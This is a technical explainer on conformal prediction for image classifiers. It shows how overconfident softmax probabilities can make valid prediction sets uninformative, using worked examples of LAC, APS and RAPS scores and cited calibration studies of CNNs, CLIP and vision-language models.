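# Overconfident Neural Networks and Conformal Prediction: Why Prediction Sets Can Fail to Show When an Image Classifier Is Unreliable

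## How conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a set of labels

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single best answer with a set of answers. An image classifier, a program that labels pictures from a fixed list, normally returns one label per picture, such as fox. With conformal prediction, it might return {fox} for one photograph and {fox, wolf, dog} for another. The user chooses an error rate beforehand. If it is 10%, a common choice, the method makes the sets large enough to contain the true label for at least 90% of new pictures on average. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the idea in the 1990s. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues published split conformal prediction, the version that most people now use with neural networks because it needs no retraining and very little computing.

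Conformal prediction is appealing because its 90% coverage holds for any classifier, even a bad one, but that figure is an average over pictures. How useful a particular set is depends on the classifier's probabilities, and neural networks often give probabilities that are too high, assigning 0.99 to wrong labels as well as right ones. Conformal prediction can then return a small set that looks certain for a picture that the network has misclassified.

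### Softmax probabilities, confidence and its errors

A neural network that chooses among $K$ labels ends in $K$ raw numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, which can have any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$\hat\pi_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

For example, a network with four labels might give a photograph logits of 2.49 for fox, 1.61 for wolf, 0.70 for dog and 0 for cat. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, the difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. Fox's lead of 0.88 over wolf makes it about 2.4 times as probable, and a lead of 5 would make it about 148 times as probable.

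The softmax probability of the top-ranked label, here 0.60, is the network's confidence. Ideally, it would match how often the network is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. A network is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its share of correct predictions, and underconfident if it is lower.

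The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Nobody can check the match at every exact confidence value with finitely many images, so the ECE groups predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence. In each bin $B_m$ it compares the share of correct predictions, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, with the average confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$, and it weights the gaps by the number of images in the bin, out of $N$ in total:

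$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose 60 of 100 images have an average confidence of 0.95 and the network is right on 85% of them, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.65 and the network is right on 60%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Because the formula takes absolute values, an underconfident network could also have an ECE of 0.08. ECE also uses only the top-ranked label, so a network can have an ECE near zero while its probabilities for the 50th or 500th label are very inaccurate. Some of the conformal methods below add up these lower-ranked probabilities.

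### Temperature scaling

The most popular repair is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$\hat\pi_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that you can get the same result without the logits, by raising each softmax probability to the power $1/T$ and dividing by the new total. For the fox photograph, $T = 2$ means taking square roots, and the probabilities become roughly 0.43, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.12. With $T = 0.5$ they become 0.83, 0.14, 0.02 and 0.01. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the labels, so it doesn't affect accuracy. As $T$ grows, the probabilities approach equality, and as it shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the top label. Mattei and Loureiro prove that a higher temperature always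 means higher entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is.

To choose $T$, practitioners minimise the cross-entropy on labelled images that were not used in training. The cross-entropy is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label. Minimising it is easy, since Mattei and Loureiro show that the loss is convex in $1/T$ and has exactly one minimum as long as the network gets at least one of those images wrong. If the network gets none wrong, fitting drives $T$ towards zero and makes the network as confident as possible, which is a risk with a small sample. For an overconfident network, the fitted $T$ is normally above 1.

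Temperature scaling applies one parameter to every image. Two images with identical logits therefore get identical confidence at every temperature, even if one of the two predictions is wrong.

### The procedure, step by step

Confidence calibration adjusts the probabilities. Split conformal prediction leaves them as they are and learns from labelled examples how far to trust them. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the recipe, which starts from a trained network and an error rate $\alpha$ such as 0.1:

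1. Choose a nonconformity score $s(x, y)$, a number that says how badly label $y$ fits image $x$ according to the network. Higher means a worse fit.
2. Collect a calibration set of $n$ labelled images that the training did not use, and compute the score of each image with its true label: $s_1, \dots, s_n$.
3. Find the threshold $\hat q$, the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil / n$ quantile of those scores. The brackets mean rounding up.
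4. For a new image, compute the score of every possible label and keep each label whose score is at or below $\hat q$.

With 500 calibration images and $\alpha = 0.1$, step 3 gives 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, which rounds up to 451. The threshold is the 451st smallest of the 500 scores, one place higher than a plain 90% quantile. This correction makes the guarantee exact for finite samples. It also means the method needs a minimum number of calibration images. With only eight, the formula gives a rank of nine, but there is no ninth score, so the method returns every label.

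The calibration images must be ones the network was not trained on. A network fits its training images unusually well, so their scores, and any threshold computed from them, would be too low.

Followed correctly, the four steps give marginal coverage. For a new image $X$ with true label $Y$ and prediction set $C(X)$,

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \mathbb{P}\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

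The lower bound always holds for exchangeable data. The upper bound holds only if no scores are tied. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that ties raise the upper bound by the probability that the new image's score equals a calibration score. This matters for very confident networks because many of their softmax probabilities can round to exactly 1, which produces ties. Without ties, the coverage is known exactly, and in the example with 500 images it is 451/501, or 90.02%.

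This probability averages over possible calibration sets as well as over new images. Anyone who deploys a classifier has only one calibration set, which will give coverage somewhat above or below the target. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 calibration images and a 90% target, the long-run coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%.

### Why exchangeability is enough

The proof makes no use of the network's accuracy. It needs the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would leave their joint distribution the same. Independent draws from one source have this property, and so do draws without replacement from a fixed pool. (Images from a new hospital or a new camera may not.)

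Training fixed the network and the score function before calibration began, so the same function gives each of the $n+1$ images, paired with its true label, a score. These scores are then exchangeable too. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) describes the new point as having "no special status amongst the calibration data". Ties aside, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks. It is therefore among the $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ smallest scores with probability $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$.

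The threshold is the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ calibration scores, whereas the argument ranks all $n+1$ scores, but the two comparisons always agree. If the new score is at or below the threshold, at most $k-1$ calibration scores are strictly below it, so its rank among all $n+1$ is at most $k$. If it is above the threshold, at least $k$ calibration scores are below it, so its rank is greater than $k$. The true label's score is therefore at or below the threshold at least $1-\alpha$ of the time. Since the set includes every label whose score is at or below the threshold, it contains the true label at least that often.

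Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, interpret the same argument as a statistical test. Each candidate label is attached to the new image, and the test checks whether the labelled image looks exchangeable with the calibration set. The prediction set contains every label that the test does not reject. If the score is poor at distinguishing wrong labels from right ones, the test has little power and rejects few wrong labels.

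### Three scores on one photograph

Everything specific to image classification sits in the choice of score. Three of them dominate the literature, and all three start from softmax probabilities.

LAC, named after the "least ambiguous" classifiers of *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016), uses one minus the label's own softmax probability:

$$s_{\mathrm{LAC}}(x,y) = 1 - \hat\pi_y(x)$$

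The set then contains every label with a softmax probability of at least $1-\hat q$. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (Dabah and Tirer, 2024) notes that LAC would give the smallest possible average set size if the softmax probabilities were the true ones. More recently, Tibshirani and colleagues showed that the best score for making sets small on average is the inverse of the label's true conditional probability. For true probabilities, this score ranks labels exactly as LAC does. Both results favor LAC on the assumption that the softmax probabilities are the true ones, which an overconfident network does not meet.

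Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, objected that LAC applies one probability cut-off to easy images, where a single label has nearly all the probability, and to hard ones, where many labels share it. The average can then come out right while coverage on particular kinds of image does not. Their alternative, adaptive prediction sets (APS), imitates what someone who knew the true probabilities would do for each image: add labels from the top of the ranking until their probabilities sum to $1-\alpha$. The score of a label is the running total at the point where the label enters. With $\hat\pi_{(i)}$ for the $i$-th largest probability and $L_y$ for the rank of label $y$,

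$$s_{\mathrm{APS}}(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{L_y} \hat\pi_{(i)}(x)$$

Calibration corrects for errors in the network's probabilities. If sets holding 93% of the softmax probability contain the true label for 90% of the calibration images, the method uses 93% as the threshold for 90% coverage.

APS sums over everything ranked above the label, so errors in many small probabilities add up. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, argue that the order of labels far down the list is mostly chance, and that APS has to return long sets to catch the true labels that end up there. Their regularized version, RAPS, adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for every rank beyond a chosen rank $k_{\mathrm{reg}}$:

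$$s_{\mathrm{RAPS}}(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{L_y} \hat\pi_{(i)}(x) + \lambda \cdot \max(0,\; L_y - k_{\mathrm{reg}})$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives APS again. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $k_{\mathrm{reg}} = 1$, the scores for the fox photograph are as follows.

| Label | Softmax probability | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| wolf | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
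| cat | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

Each score needs its own threshold from the calibration set. Suppose these come out at 0.70 for LAC, 0.96 for APS and 1.00 for RAPS. Then LAC returns {fox}, APS returns {fox, wolf, dog} and RAPS returns {fox, wolf}. The network, the photograph and the 90% guarantee are the same in all three cases. (Code for APS differs in a detail that can matter. Angelopoulos and Bates include one further label, the one that carries the total up to or past the threshold, so that no set is ever empty. Under that rule cat would get in as well.)

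The original APS also has a random term. A running total moves in jumps, so a set that stops at a whole label usually overshoots its target. Romano and colleagues give a small case: the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the target is only 50%. The top label alone already covers 60%. Returning an empty set one time in six brings the coverage down to exactly 50%. In general the random version counts only a fraction $u$ of the label's own probability, where $u$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 for each image:

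$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{L_y - 1} \hat\pi_{(i)}(x) + u \cdot \hat\pi_y(x)$$

These scores are lower than the plain ones, and so is their threshold. If the threshold is 0.88, the set always includes fox and wolf and never includes cat. It includes dog when 0.85 + 0.10$u$ is at most 0.88, which happens for 30% of the draws of $u$. The same photograph can therefore get two labels on one run and three on another.

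Whether the random term is acceptable depends on the use. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) raises the objection that a patient would not want a diagnosis to change with a random seed. Researchers still use the term because it brings coverage close to the target. Anyone comparing published set sizes should check which version produced them, because some papers, such as Dabah and Tirer's, print the plain formulas for APS and RAPS but run the random ones.

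The choice of score can greatly affect the size of the sets. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs with 1,000 labels, Angelopoulos and colleagues ran APS and RAPS on the same network, a ResNeXt-101, with a 90% target. Both met the target almost exactly, but the APS sets held 19 labels on average and the RAPS sets held 2.

### Three ways a valid set can be uninformative

A prediction set is useful when it changes what its reader does next. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) describes a patient who has one of four diseases, A to D. If the prediction set at the 95% level is {B, D}, the doctor knows that the next test has to distinguish B from D. Prediction sets can fail to help in this way for three reasons, all of which can occur even when the coverage guarantee is valid.

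Prediction sets can fail by being singletons for almost every image, whether the label is right or wrong. If a network has a confidence of 0.99 on every image and is correct on 460 of 500 calibration images, then under LAC, 460 of the scores are 0.01 and the other 40 are at least 0.99. The threshold is the 451st smallest score, 0.01, so each new image gets only its top label. Coverage is about 92%, which is valid and exceeds the 90% target because of the ties. But the reader can't distinguish the 8% of singletons that are wrong from the correct ones, and so learns nothing from them beyond the network's overall accuracy.

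Sets can also hold too many labels to guide a decision. In the extreme case, the score is random noise unrelated to the image. Each label then passes a threshold set for 90% coverage with a probability of about 0.9, so on a problem with 1,000 labels the method returns about 900 of them. The set still contains the true label 90% of the time, as guaranteed. Angelopoulos and Bates use noise scores to illustrate that the guarantee holds for any score, but the usefulness of the sets depends almost entirely on the choice of score. The user decides how many labels are too many. For example, a doctor may be able to choose a test if the set narrows four possible diseases to two, but not if it contains all four.

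The remaining failure is that a large set may not mean a hard image, although readers naturally take it that way. Nothing in the four steps makes set size follow difficulty. If the score is the label's rank, the threshold is also a rank, and every image, clear or blurred, gets the same number of labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues mention sets that always hold five labels as an example of valid coverage without any adaptation to the image. The example is realistic. A ResNet152 network that Dabah and Tirer tested on ImageNet had the true label among its top five for 94.0% of images, so the top five alone would satisfy a 90% target. Even when set sizes vary, the large sets may not fall on the hard images. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore advise looking at how widely the sizes spread, then checking that large sets occur on hard examples.

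Fixing one of these failures can easily worsen another, and judging methods by average set size, the most common measure, makes this more likely. Bellotti and Zhao describe set size as "the smaller the better", except for the empty set. By that standard, the network that gives 0.99 on every image is close to ideal, because its sets average exactly one label. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the procedure with the smallest average size is not necessarily the best, and they are right wherever people use set size to decide which predictions to check. Reducing the average from 19 labels to 2 makes the sets easier to act on, but the average alone doesn't show whether the images with more than one label are the ones that are hard for the network.

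## Which vision models are overconfident, and why

The usual way of training pushes classifiers toward the behavior of the invented network above, though no ordinary classifier gives 0.99 to every image. How overconfident a model is depends on how it was trained, any later adaptation, and how its users calculate its confidence. Image classifiers of the mid-2010s were mostly overconfident, but several newer ones are underconfident on images like those they were trained on. Overconfidence persists in adapted versions of the image-text model CLIP and in models that give written answers to questions about images.

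### How training raises confidence

Training changes a network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy. This loss stays above zero even when the network ranks the true label first. For the fox photograph, it is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. If training doubles all four logits, as a temperature of 0.5 would, the probability of fox rises to 0.83 and the loss falls to 0.19. Tripling them gives a probability of 0.93 and a loss of 0.07. The loss would be zero only at a probability of exactly 1, which finite logits can't produce, so when the true label ranks first, scaling up the logits always lowers the loss further.

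Misclassified images have the opposite effect. If the photograph shows a wolf, doubling the logits lowers the probability of wolf from 0.25 to 0.14 and raises the loss from 1.39 to 1.94. On held-out images, the effects of correctly classified and misclassified images balance at the scale that temperature scaling finds. But a large network can classify nearly all its training images correctly, which leaves almost no training images to counter the growth in logits. The network still misclassifies some new images, and its logits for those images are inflated too.

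Softmax confidence depends on the spread of the logits, not their overall size. Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, prove that adding the same positive constant to each of a set of non-negative logits increases the logit vector's norm but doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

### The classifiers of 2017

Guo and colleagues saw the effect in the training curves of a 110-layer ResNet, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 labels. Late in training, the network's predicted probabilities got worse, as shown by rising cross-entropy on test images, even though the test error fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore have kept the more overconfident network.

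Their measurements made overconfidence the standard assumption about neural networks. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53%, while LeNet, a less accurate five-layer design from 1998, had an ECE of 4.85%. On ImageNet, a 152-layer ResNet had an ECE of 5.48%. The exception among the image sets was a collection of photographed house numbers, with an ECE of 0.44%. The network misclassified only 1.98% of those images, so its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 1.98 percentage points.

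Guo and colleagues also varied the networks' design. Adding layers, widening them, and using batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network to make training easier, all raised the ECE. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the ECE, and increasing the penalty well past the level that gave the best accuracy lowered it further. They do not claim to have shown causes, but the pattern fits the mechanism, because capacity lets a network fit its training images completely and a penalty on large weights limits the size of the logits.

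### Newer classifiers on familiar images

By 2021 the trend that Guo and colleagues described had weakened. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared recent image classifiers and found the newest ones, notably those without convolutions, among the best calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, then found that the error had changed from overconfidence to underconfidence. They compared three models that they call current-generation (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet-50, the Vision Transformer (ViT) and the Swin Transformer). On ImageNet, ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images with an ECE of 0.094, while ViT was right on 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. ConvNeXt had the larger calibration error because its confidence was too low. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%.

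Temperature scaling with $T$ below 1 easily corrects this fault. It reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016, slightly lower than the 0.021 it achieved for ViT. The newer models also coped better with unfamiliar images. On ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 photographs gathered later using ImageNet's original procedure, their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

Hekler and colleagues leave the cause open and name architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation and regularization as candidates. Some common training techniques would discourage large logits. Label smoothing, for example, lowers the target probability for the true label from 1 to about 0.9. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the network predicts 0.9, so higher confidence is penalised even on images the network classifies correctly. CutMix pastes part of one picture into another and divides the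 label between them, so the loss no longer favours certainty in a single label. But the six models differ in several respects at once, so comparing them on one benchmark can't show which factor matters. ViT, one of the overconfident models, was also pretrained on a dataset much larger than ImageNet.

A new architecture may not be cautious on every kind of image. In the same study, Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin images and retinal scans, using datasets of 780 to about 109,000 images. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, had lower ECE than the other two on all four datasets, even though they come from different generations. When the researchers corrupted the skin images, calibration error rose along with classification error in every model, as in older studies. They infer that the good calibration on ImageNet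 variants came from extensive pretraining on similar images, not from the architecture.

Training only a final linear layer on top of a fixed pretrained network can give good calibration on familiar data. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 networks trained this way on satellite and aerial images in *Beyond Accuracy*. On two aerial datasets, the average ECE was 0.023 for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.024 for those pretrained on everyday photographs. Both groups became overconfident under simulated cloud.

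### CLIP before and after adaptation

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has no fixed list of labels. It turns an image and a caption such as "a photo of a fox" into vectors, and measures their match by cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1. This range is too narrow for the similarities to serve directly as logits. With 1,000 labels, even a similarity of 1 for one caption and −1 for all the others would give a confidence of only 0.7%. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes the probabilities from raw similarities as nearly uniform, and rescales them. CLIP divides the similarities by a small temperature learned in training. Murugesan and colleagues measured an ECE of just 1.90% on ImageNet for the ResNet-50 version with that temperature.

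Adapting CLIP often makes its calibration worse. One popular method, CoOp, keeps CLIP fixed and learns the wording of the caption from a few labelled images. Murugesan and colleagues trained CoOp on 16 ImageNet images per label and tested it on four altered or harder versions of ImageNet. For the ResNet-50 model, average accuracy barely changed, from 40.62% to 40.86%, but the ECE rose from 7.18% to 10.97%. For a larger transformer version, accuracy rose from 57.15% to 58.41% and the ECE from 4.78% to 6.61%.

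Another method, test-time prompt tuning, adjusts the caption separately for each new image and uses no labels. It minimises the entropy of the prediction, which directly pushes the model to concentrate probability on its top label, whether or not that label is right. Across 11 datasets, it raised average accuracy from 56.03% to 58.03% but more than doubled the ECE, from 5.04% to 11.27%, though the ECE fell slightly on the pet and car datasets.

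Murugesan and colleagues blame the wider range of the logits, from smallest to largest, and they tested this by shrinking each image's logits back to their range before adaptation. For CoOp on the ResNet-50 model, this lowered the ECE from 10.97% to 7.82% without changing any predicted labels. Shrinking the range to half its original width raised the ECE to 24.44%. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) also finds that the change in logits during fine-tuning is statistically associated with calibration error.

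Overconfidence of this kind doesn't necessarily enlarge prediction sets. In *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024), adapting CLIP with a few labelled images made its sets smaller on familiar data, although the introduction describes adapted models as overconfident.

### The level of confidence and its power to rank

The ECE measures whether the level of confidence is right. A separate matter is whether correct predictions get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Consider three networks that each classify 200 images and get 120 right:

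| Network | Confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 on 100 images (90 right), 0.38 on the other 100 (30 right) | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.60 on all 200 images | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.99 on all 200 images | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Network A is overconfident by 8 points in both groups, but its confidence is still useful because someone who checks the 100 low-confidence images by hand will find 70 of the 80 errors. Network B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no use for choosing which images to check. Lehmann and colleagues also point out that this can happen. Network C is overconfident, and its confidence is no use for choosing images either. Subtracting 0.08 from every confidence would calibrate network A, but no adjustment of the confidence alone could make B or C rank its predictions by how likely they are to be correct.

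For conformal prediction, the ranking of a network's softmax probabilities matters more than their size. LAC computes its threshold from the same network's scores, so applying the same increasing function to every softmax probability moves the scores and the threshold together and leaves every prediction set unchanged. The calibration set therefore compensates for this kind of overconfidence, but it can't restore a ranking that the network has lost.

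(Temperature scaling is not quite a function of this kind, because the new probability depends on all of an image's logits. Take one image with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another with 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. At $T = 0.5$ their confidences become 0.51 and 0.63, so the order of the two images reverses.)

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) describes a model that behaved very much like network C. Erol tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an Alibaba model that writes its answers as text, on 2,000 questions about photographs from the VQAv2 benchmark. The model's mean confidence was 0.999 and its accuracy was 55.6%, for an ECE of 0.443, almost the largest overconfidence possible at that accuracy. On a captioning task, all 2,000 confidences were again above 0.9, but the ECE was only 0.087 because Erol's lenient test counted 91% of the captions as correct.

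The experiment's setup may have exaggerated the result. Erol ran a version of the model compressed to 4-bit weights, and calculated confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens (the pieces of text that make it up). For a one-word answer, this mean can approach 1 simply because the wording is predictable. Erol concludes that the confidence scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones. That is true for any practical cut-off, but the ECE can't show whether tiny differences, such as 0.9990 against 0.9999, still help to separate them.

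Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) measured the level and ranking of confidence separately in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*. They asked eight open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters questions about medical images, and used agreement among 20 sampled answers as one measure of confidence. All eight were overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Greater size didn't eliminate the gap, which was 30 points for both the smallest and largest Qwen3-VL models.

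They also asked the models to state their confidence as a number, and corrected it with Platt scaling, which fits an increasing S-shaped curve to labelled examples. On closed questions, such as those with a yes or no answer, this cut the average ECE of three mid-sized models from 0.243 to 0.038. Their AUROCs did not change, remaining at 0.600, 0.522 and 0.558. The corrected confidences were about right on average, but still barely better than chance at picking out errors. AUROC improved only when Byun and colleagues also used a score for whether the answer depended on the image, which raised it by an average of 5.3 points across the eight models.

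A model can also get much worse at giving its correct answers higher confidence than its errors, while its accuracy hardly changes. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on photographs of cat and dog breeds, one that answers directly and one that writes out its reasoning first. Accuracy was 79.3% for the direct version and 77.2% for the reasoning version. The paper measured ranking with a ratio that is 1 when every error has lower confidence than every correct answer and 0 when the order is random. This ratio was 0.710 for the direct version and 0.120 for the reasoning version.

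Their explanation is that the model usually settles on an answer in its written reasoning before giving it formally. The final answer is then easy to predict from the preceding text, so its probability is high whether it is right or wrong. To test this, they hid every mention of the chosen answer in Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning on general-knowledge questions about pictures, then recalculated the model's confidence in the same answers. The ranking measure rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 it achieved without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random words raised the measure only to 0.210.

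## How peaked softmax outputs produce singletons, empty sets or very long sets

The effect of very high confidence on prediction sets is easiest to see with LAC, because its threshold is a single cut-off on the softmax probability. If a network gives nearly all the probability to one label on almost every image, the cut-off tends to be close to 1 or close to 0. A cut-off near 1 produces sets with one label or none, while one near 0 can produce sets with dozens. The same network can produce either result, depending on the coverage target.

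### One network at two coverage targets

Suppose a network with 1,000 labels classifies 950 of 1,000 calibration images correctly and gives its top label a probability of at least 0.95 on every image. On the 950 correct images, the top label is the true one, so its LAC score (one minus its probability) is at most 0.05. On the other 50, the true label has a probability of at most 0.05, so its score is at least 0.95. When the scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the 950 correct images therefore come before the 50 errors.

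With $\alpha = 0.10$, the threshold is the 901st smallest score, since 1,001 × 0.9 is 900.9, which rounds up to 901. That score comes from a correctly classified image. If the network's confidence on that image was 0.99, the threshold is 0.01, and a label needs a probability of at least 0.99 to enter a set. Two labels can't both reach 0.99, so no set holds more than one.

New images should give roughly the same results as the 1,000 calibration images. The network classified 901 of those correctly with a confidence of at least 0.99, and similar new images get a singleton with the correct label. It classified another 49 correctly but with lower confidence, and images like these get an empty set. Suppose 47 of the 50 errors also had a confidence of at least 0.99. Images like these get a singleton with the wrong label, and images like the other three errors get an empty set. In total, 948 of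 every 1,000 sets have one label and 52 are empty, and coverage meets the 90% target.

With $\alpha = 0.02$, the threshold is the 981st score, which is the 31st of the 50 errors. The true label of that image might have had a probability of 0.0005. Every label with at least that probability is included in the prediction set, so the set's size depends on probabilities that hardly affected the network's training loss. Two images that both have a confidence of 0.99 can therefore get sets of very different sizes. If the network spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over the other 999 labels, each gets about 0.00001 and the set is a singleton. If it gives 0.0005 to each of 20 labels, the set has 21 labels. At a confidence of 0.95, a set can have as many as 101.

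The cut-off is also unstable at this target, because only 19 of the 1,000 scores lie above it. The true label might have a probability of 0.001 in the 29th error and only 0.0002 in the 33rd, so a slightly different calibration set could easily change the cut-off fivefold. Overconfidence widens these gaps. If the true labels of two errors have logits 7 and 9 below that of the top label, their probabilities differ by a factor of about 7. Doubling all the logits raises the factor to about 55.

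### Where the target crosses the accuracy

The same network at two more targets shows how sudden the change is:

| Coverage target | Rank of the threshold | Image that sets it | Probability a label needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 901 | a correct image | 0.99 |
| 94.9% | 950 | the least confident correct image | 0.95 |
| 95% | 951 | the error with the most probability on its true label | 0.04 |
| 98% | 981 | the 31st of the 50 errors | 0.0005 |

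Raising the target coverage by a tenth of a percentage point lowers the required probability from 0.95 to 0.04. This happens at 95% because that is the network's accuracy, and returning only the top label for every image gives coverage equal to the accuracy. If the target is lower, LAC removes the top label from the least confident images until coverage falls to the target. A higher target requires including the true labels of some misclassified images, which rank second or lower. An overconfident network gives those labels very little probability, and LAC applies one cut-off to all images, so the cut-off has to be very low.

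The change is less abrupt for most real networks, because the scores of correctly classified and misclassified images overlap. For example, with three or more labels, a network can classify an image correctly with a confidence of 0.40, which gives a score of 0.60. It can misclassify another image while giving the true label 0.45, which gives a lower score of 0.55. The overlap shrinks as the outputs become more peaked.

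With two labels, the scores of correctly classified and misclassified images do not overlap, whatever the network's confidence. The top label has a probability of at least 0.5, so the score, which is one minus the true label's probability, is at most 0.5 for correctly classified images and at least 0.5 for misclassified ones. If the threshold is below 0.5, a label needs a probability above 0.5 to enter the set. Only one label can have that, so every set is a singleton or empty. If the threshold is 0.5 or more, the top label always enters, so no set is empty, but some may hold both labels. The first case applies when the target coverage is below the network's accuracy on the calibration set, and the second when it is above.

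Both regimes appear outside vision. In *Another Fit Bites the Dust*, Araz and Spannowsky (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish simulated particle sprays produced by top quarks from background, and ran LAC with a 90% target. On the hardest events, a network with 85% accuracy often returned both labels, while one with 93% accuracy more often returned an empty set. Araz and Spannowsky interpret the empty sets as an inability to tag either class with confidence. That is reasonable, but whether this inability produces an empty set or both labels depends on the target. With a 95% target, the more accurate network would have returned both labels for its hard events too.

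*Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) reports a more extreme case, on breast cancer data with a target coverage of 80%. Almost 19% of the sets were empty, and none held both labels. The model made so few errors that its accuracy exceeded the target, and the empty sets brought coverage down to about 80%.

### How an average set can hold 0.91 labels

Dabah and Tirer measured this effect on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, each with one of ten labels. Their ResNet50 classified 94.6% of the images correctly, and their ResNet34 95.3%. With a 90% coverage target, LAC sets averaged 0.91 labels for both networks. An average below 1 means that some sets were empty.

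ResNet50 classified 94.6% of images correctly, far enough above the target coverage that two-label sets should be very rare. If there were none, 91% of the sets were singletons and 9% were empty. Coverage was 90%, so about 90% of all images got a correct singleton and about 1% got a wrong one. LAC gave empty sets to about 4.6% of images that the network classified correctly and about 4.4% that it misclassified. Roughly half of the images with empty sets were therefore misclassified, compared with 5.4% of all images, so an empty set was a fairly good sign of a hard image here.

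With a 95% target, the average set size rose to 1.02 for ResNet50 and 1.01 for ResNet34. ResNet50's accuracy is just below that target, so some of its sets need a second label. ResNet34's accuracy is just above the target, so its average would have been slightly below 1 if every correctly classified image had scored better than every misclassified one. The average of 1.01 suggests that a few did not.

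Dabah and Tirer say temperature scaling hardly changes the size of these sets because the top label alone is enough for coverage when accuracy is well above the target. But LAC sometimes omits even the top label and returns an empty set, which is why the average set size is below 1. They also prove that temperature scaling affects coverage only through misclassified images, but the proof assumes that the set for a correctly classified image always contains the true label. Empty sets violate this assumption, which was false for about 4.6% of all images with LAC on CIFAR-10. The result does hold for versions of APS that never return an empty set.

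An empty LAC set indicates low confidence, but the random version of APS also produces empty sets when an image draws a high random number $u$. In the 1,000-image example, the score of a correctly classified image is $u$ times its confidence, so these scores are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. The misclassified images all score above 0.95. With a 90% target, the threshold is just under 0.95, and the top label enters the set whenever $u$ times the confidence is below that. About 5% of images therefore get an empty set, and an empty APS set from this network would indicate almost nothing about the image.

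### Conformal prediction uses only the order of the scores

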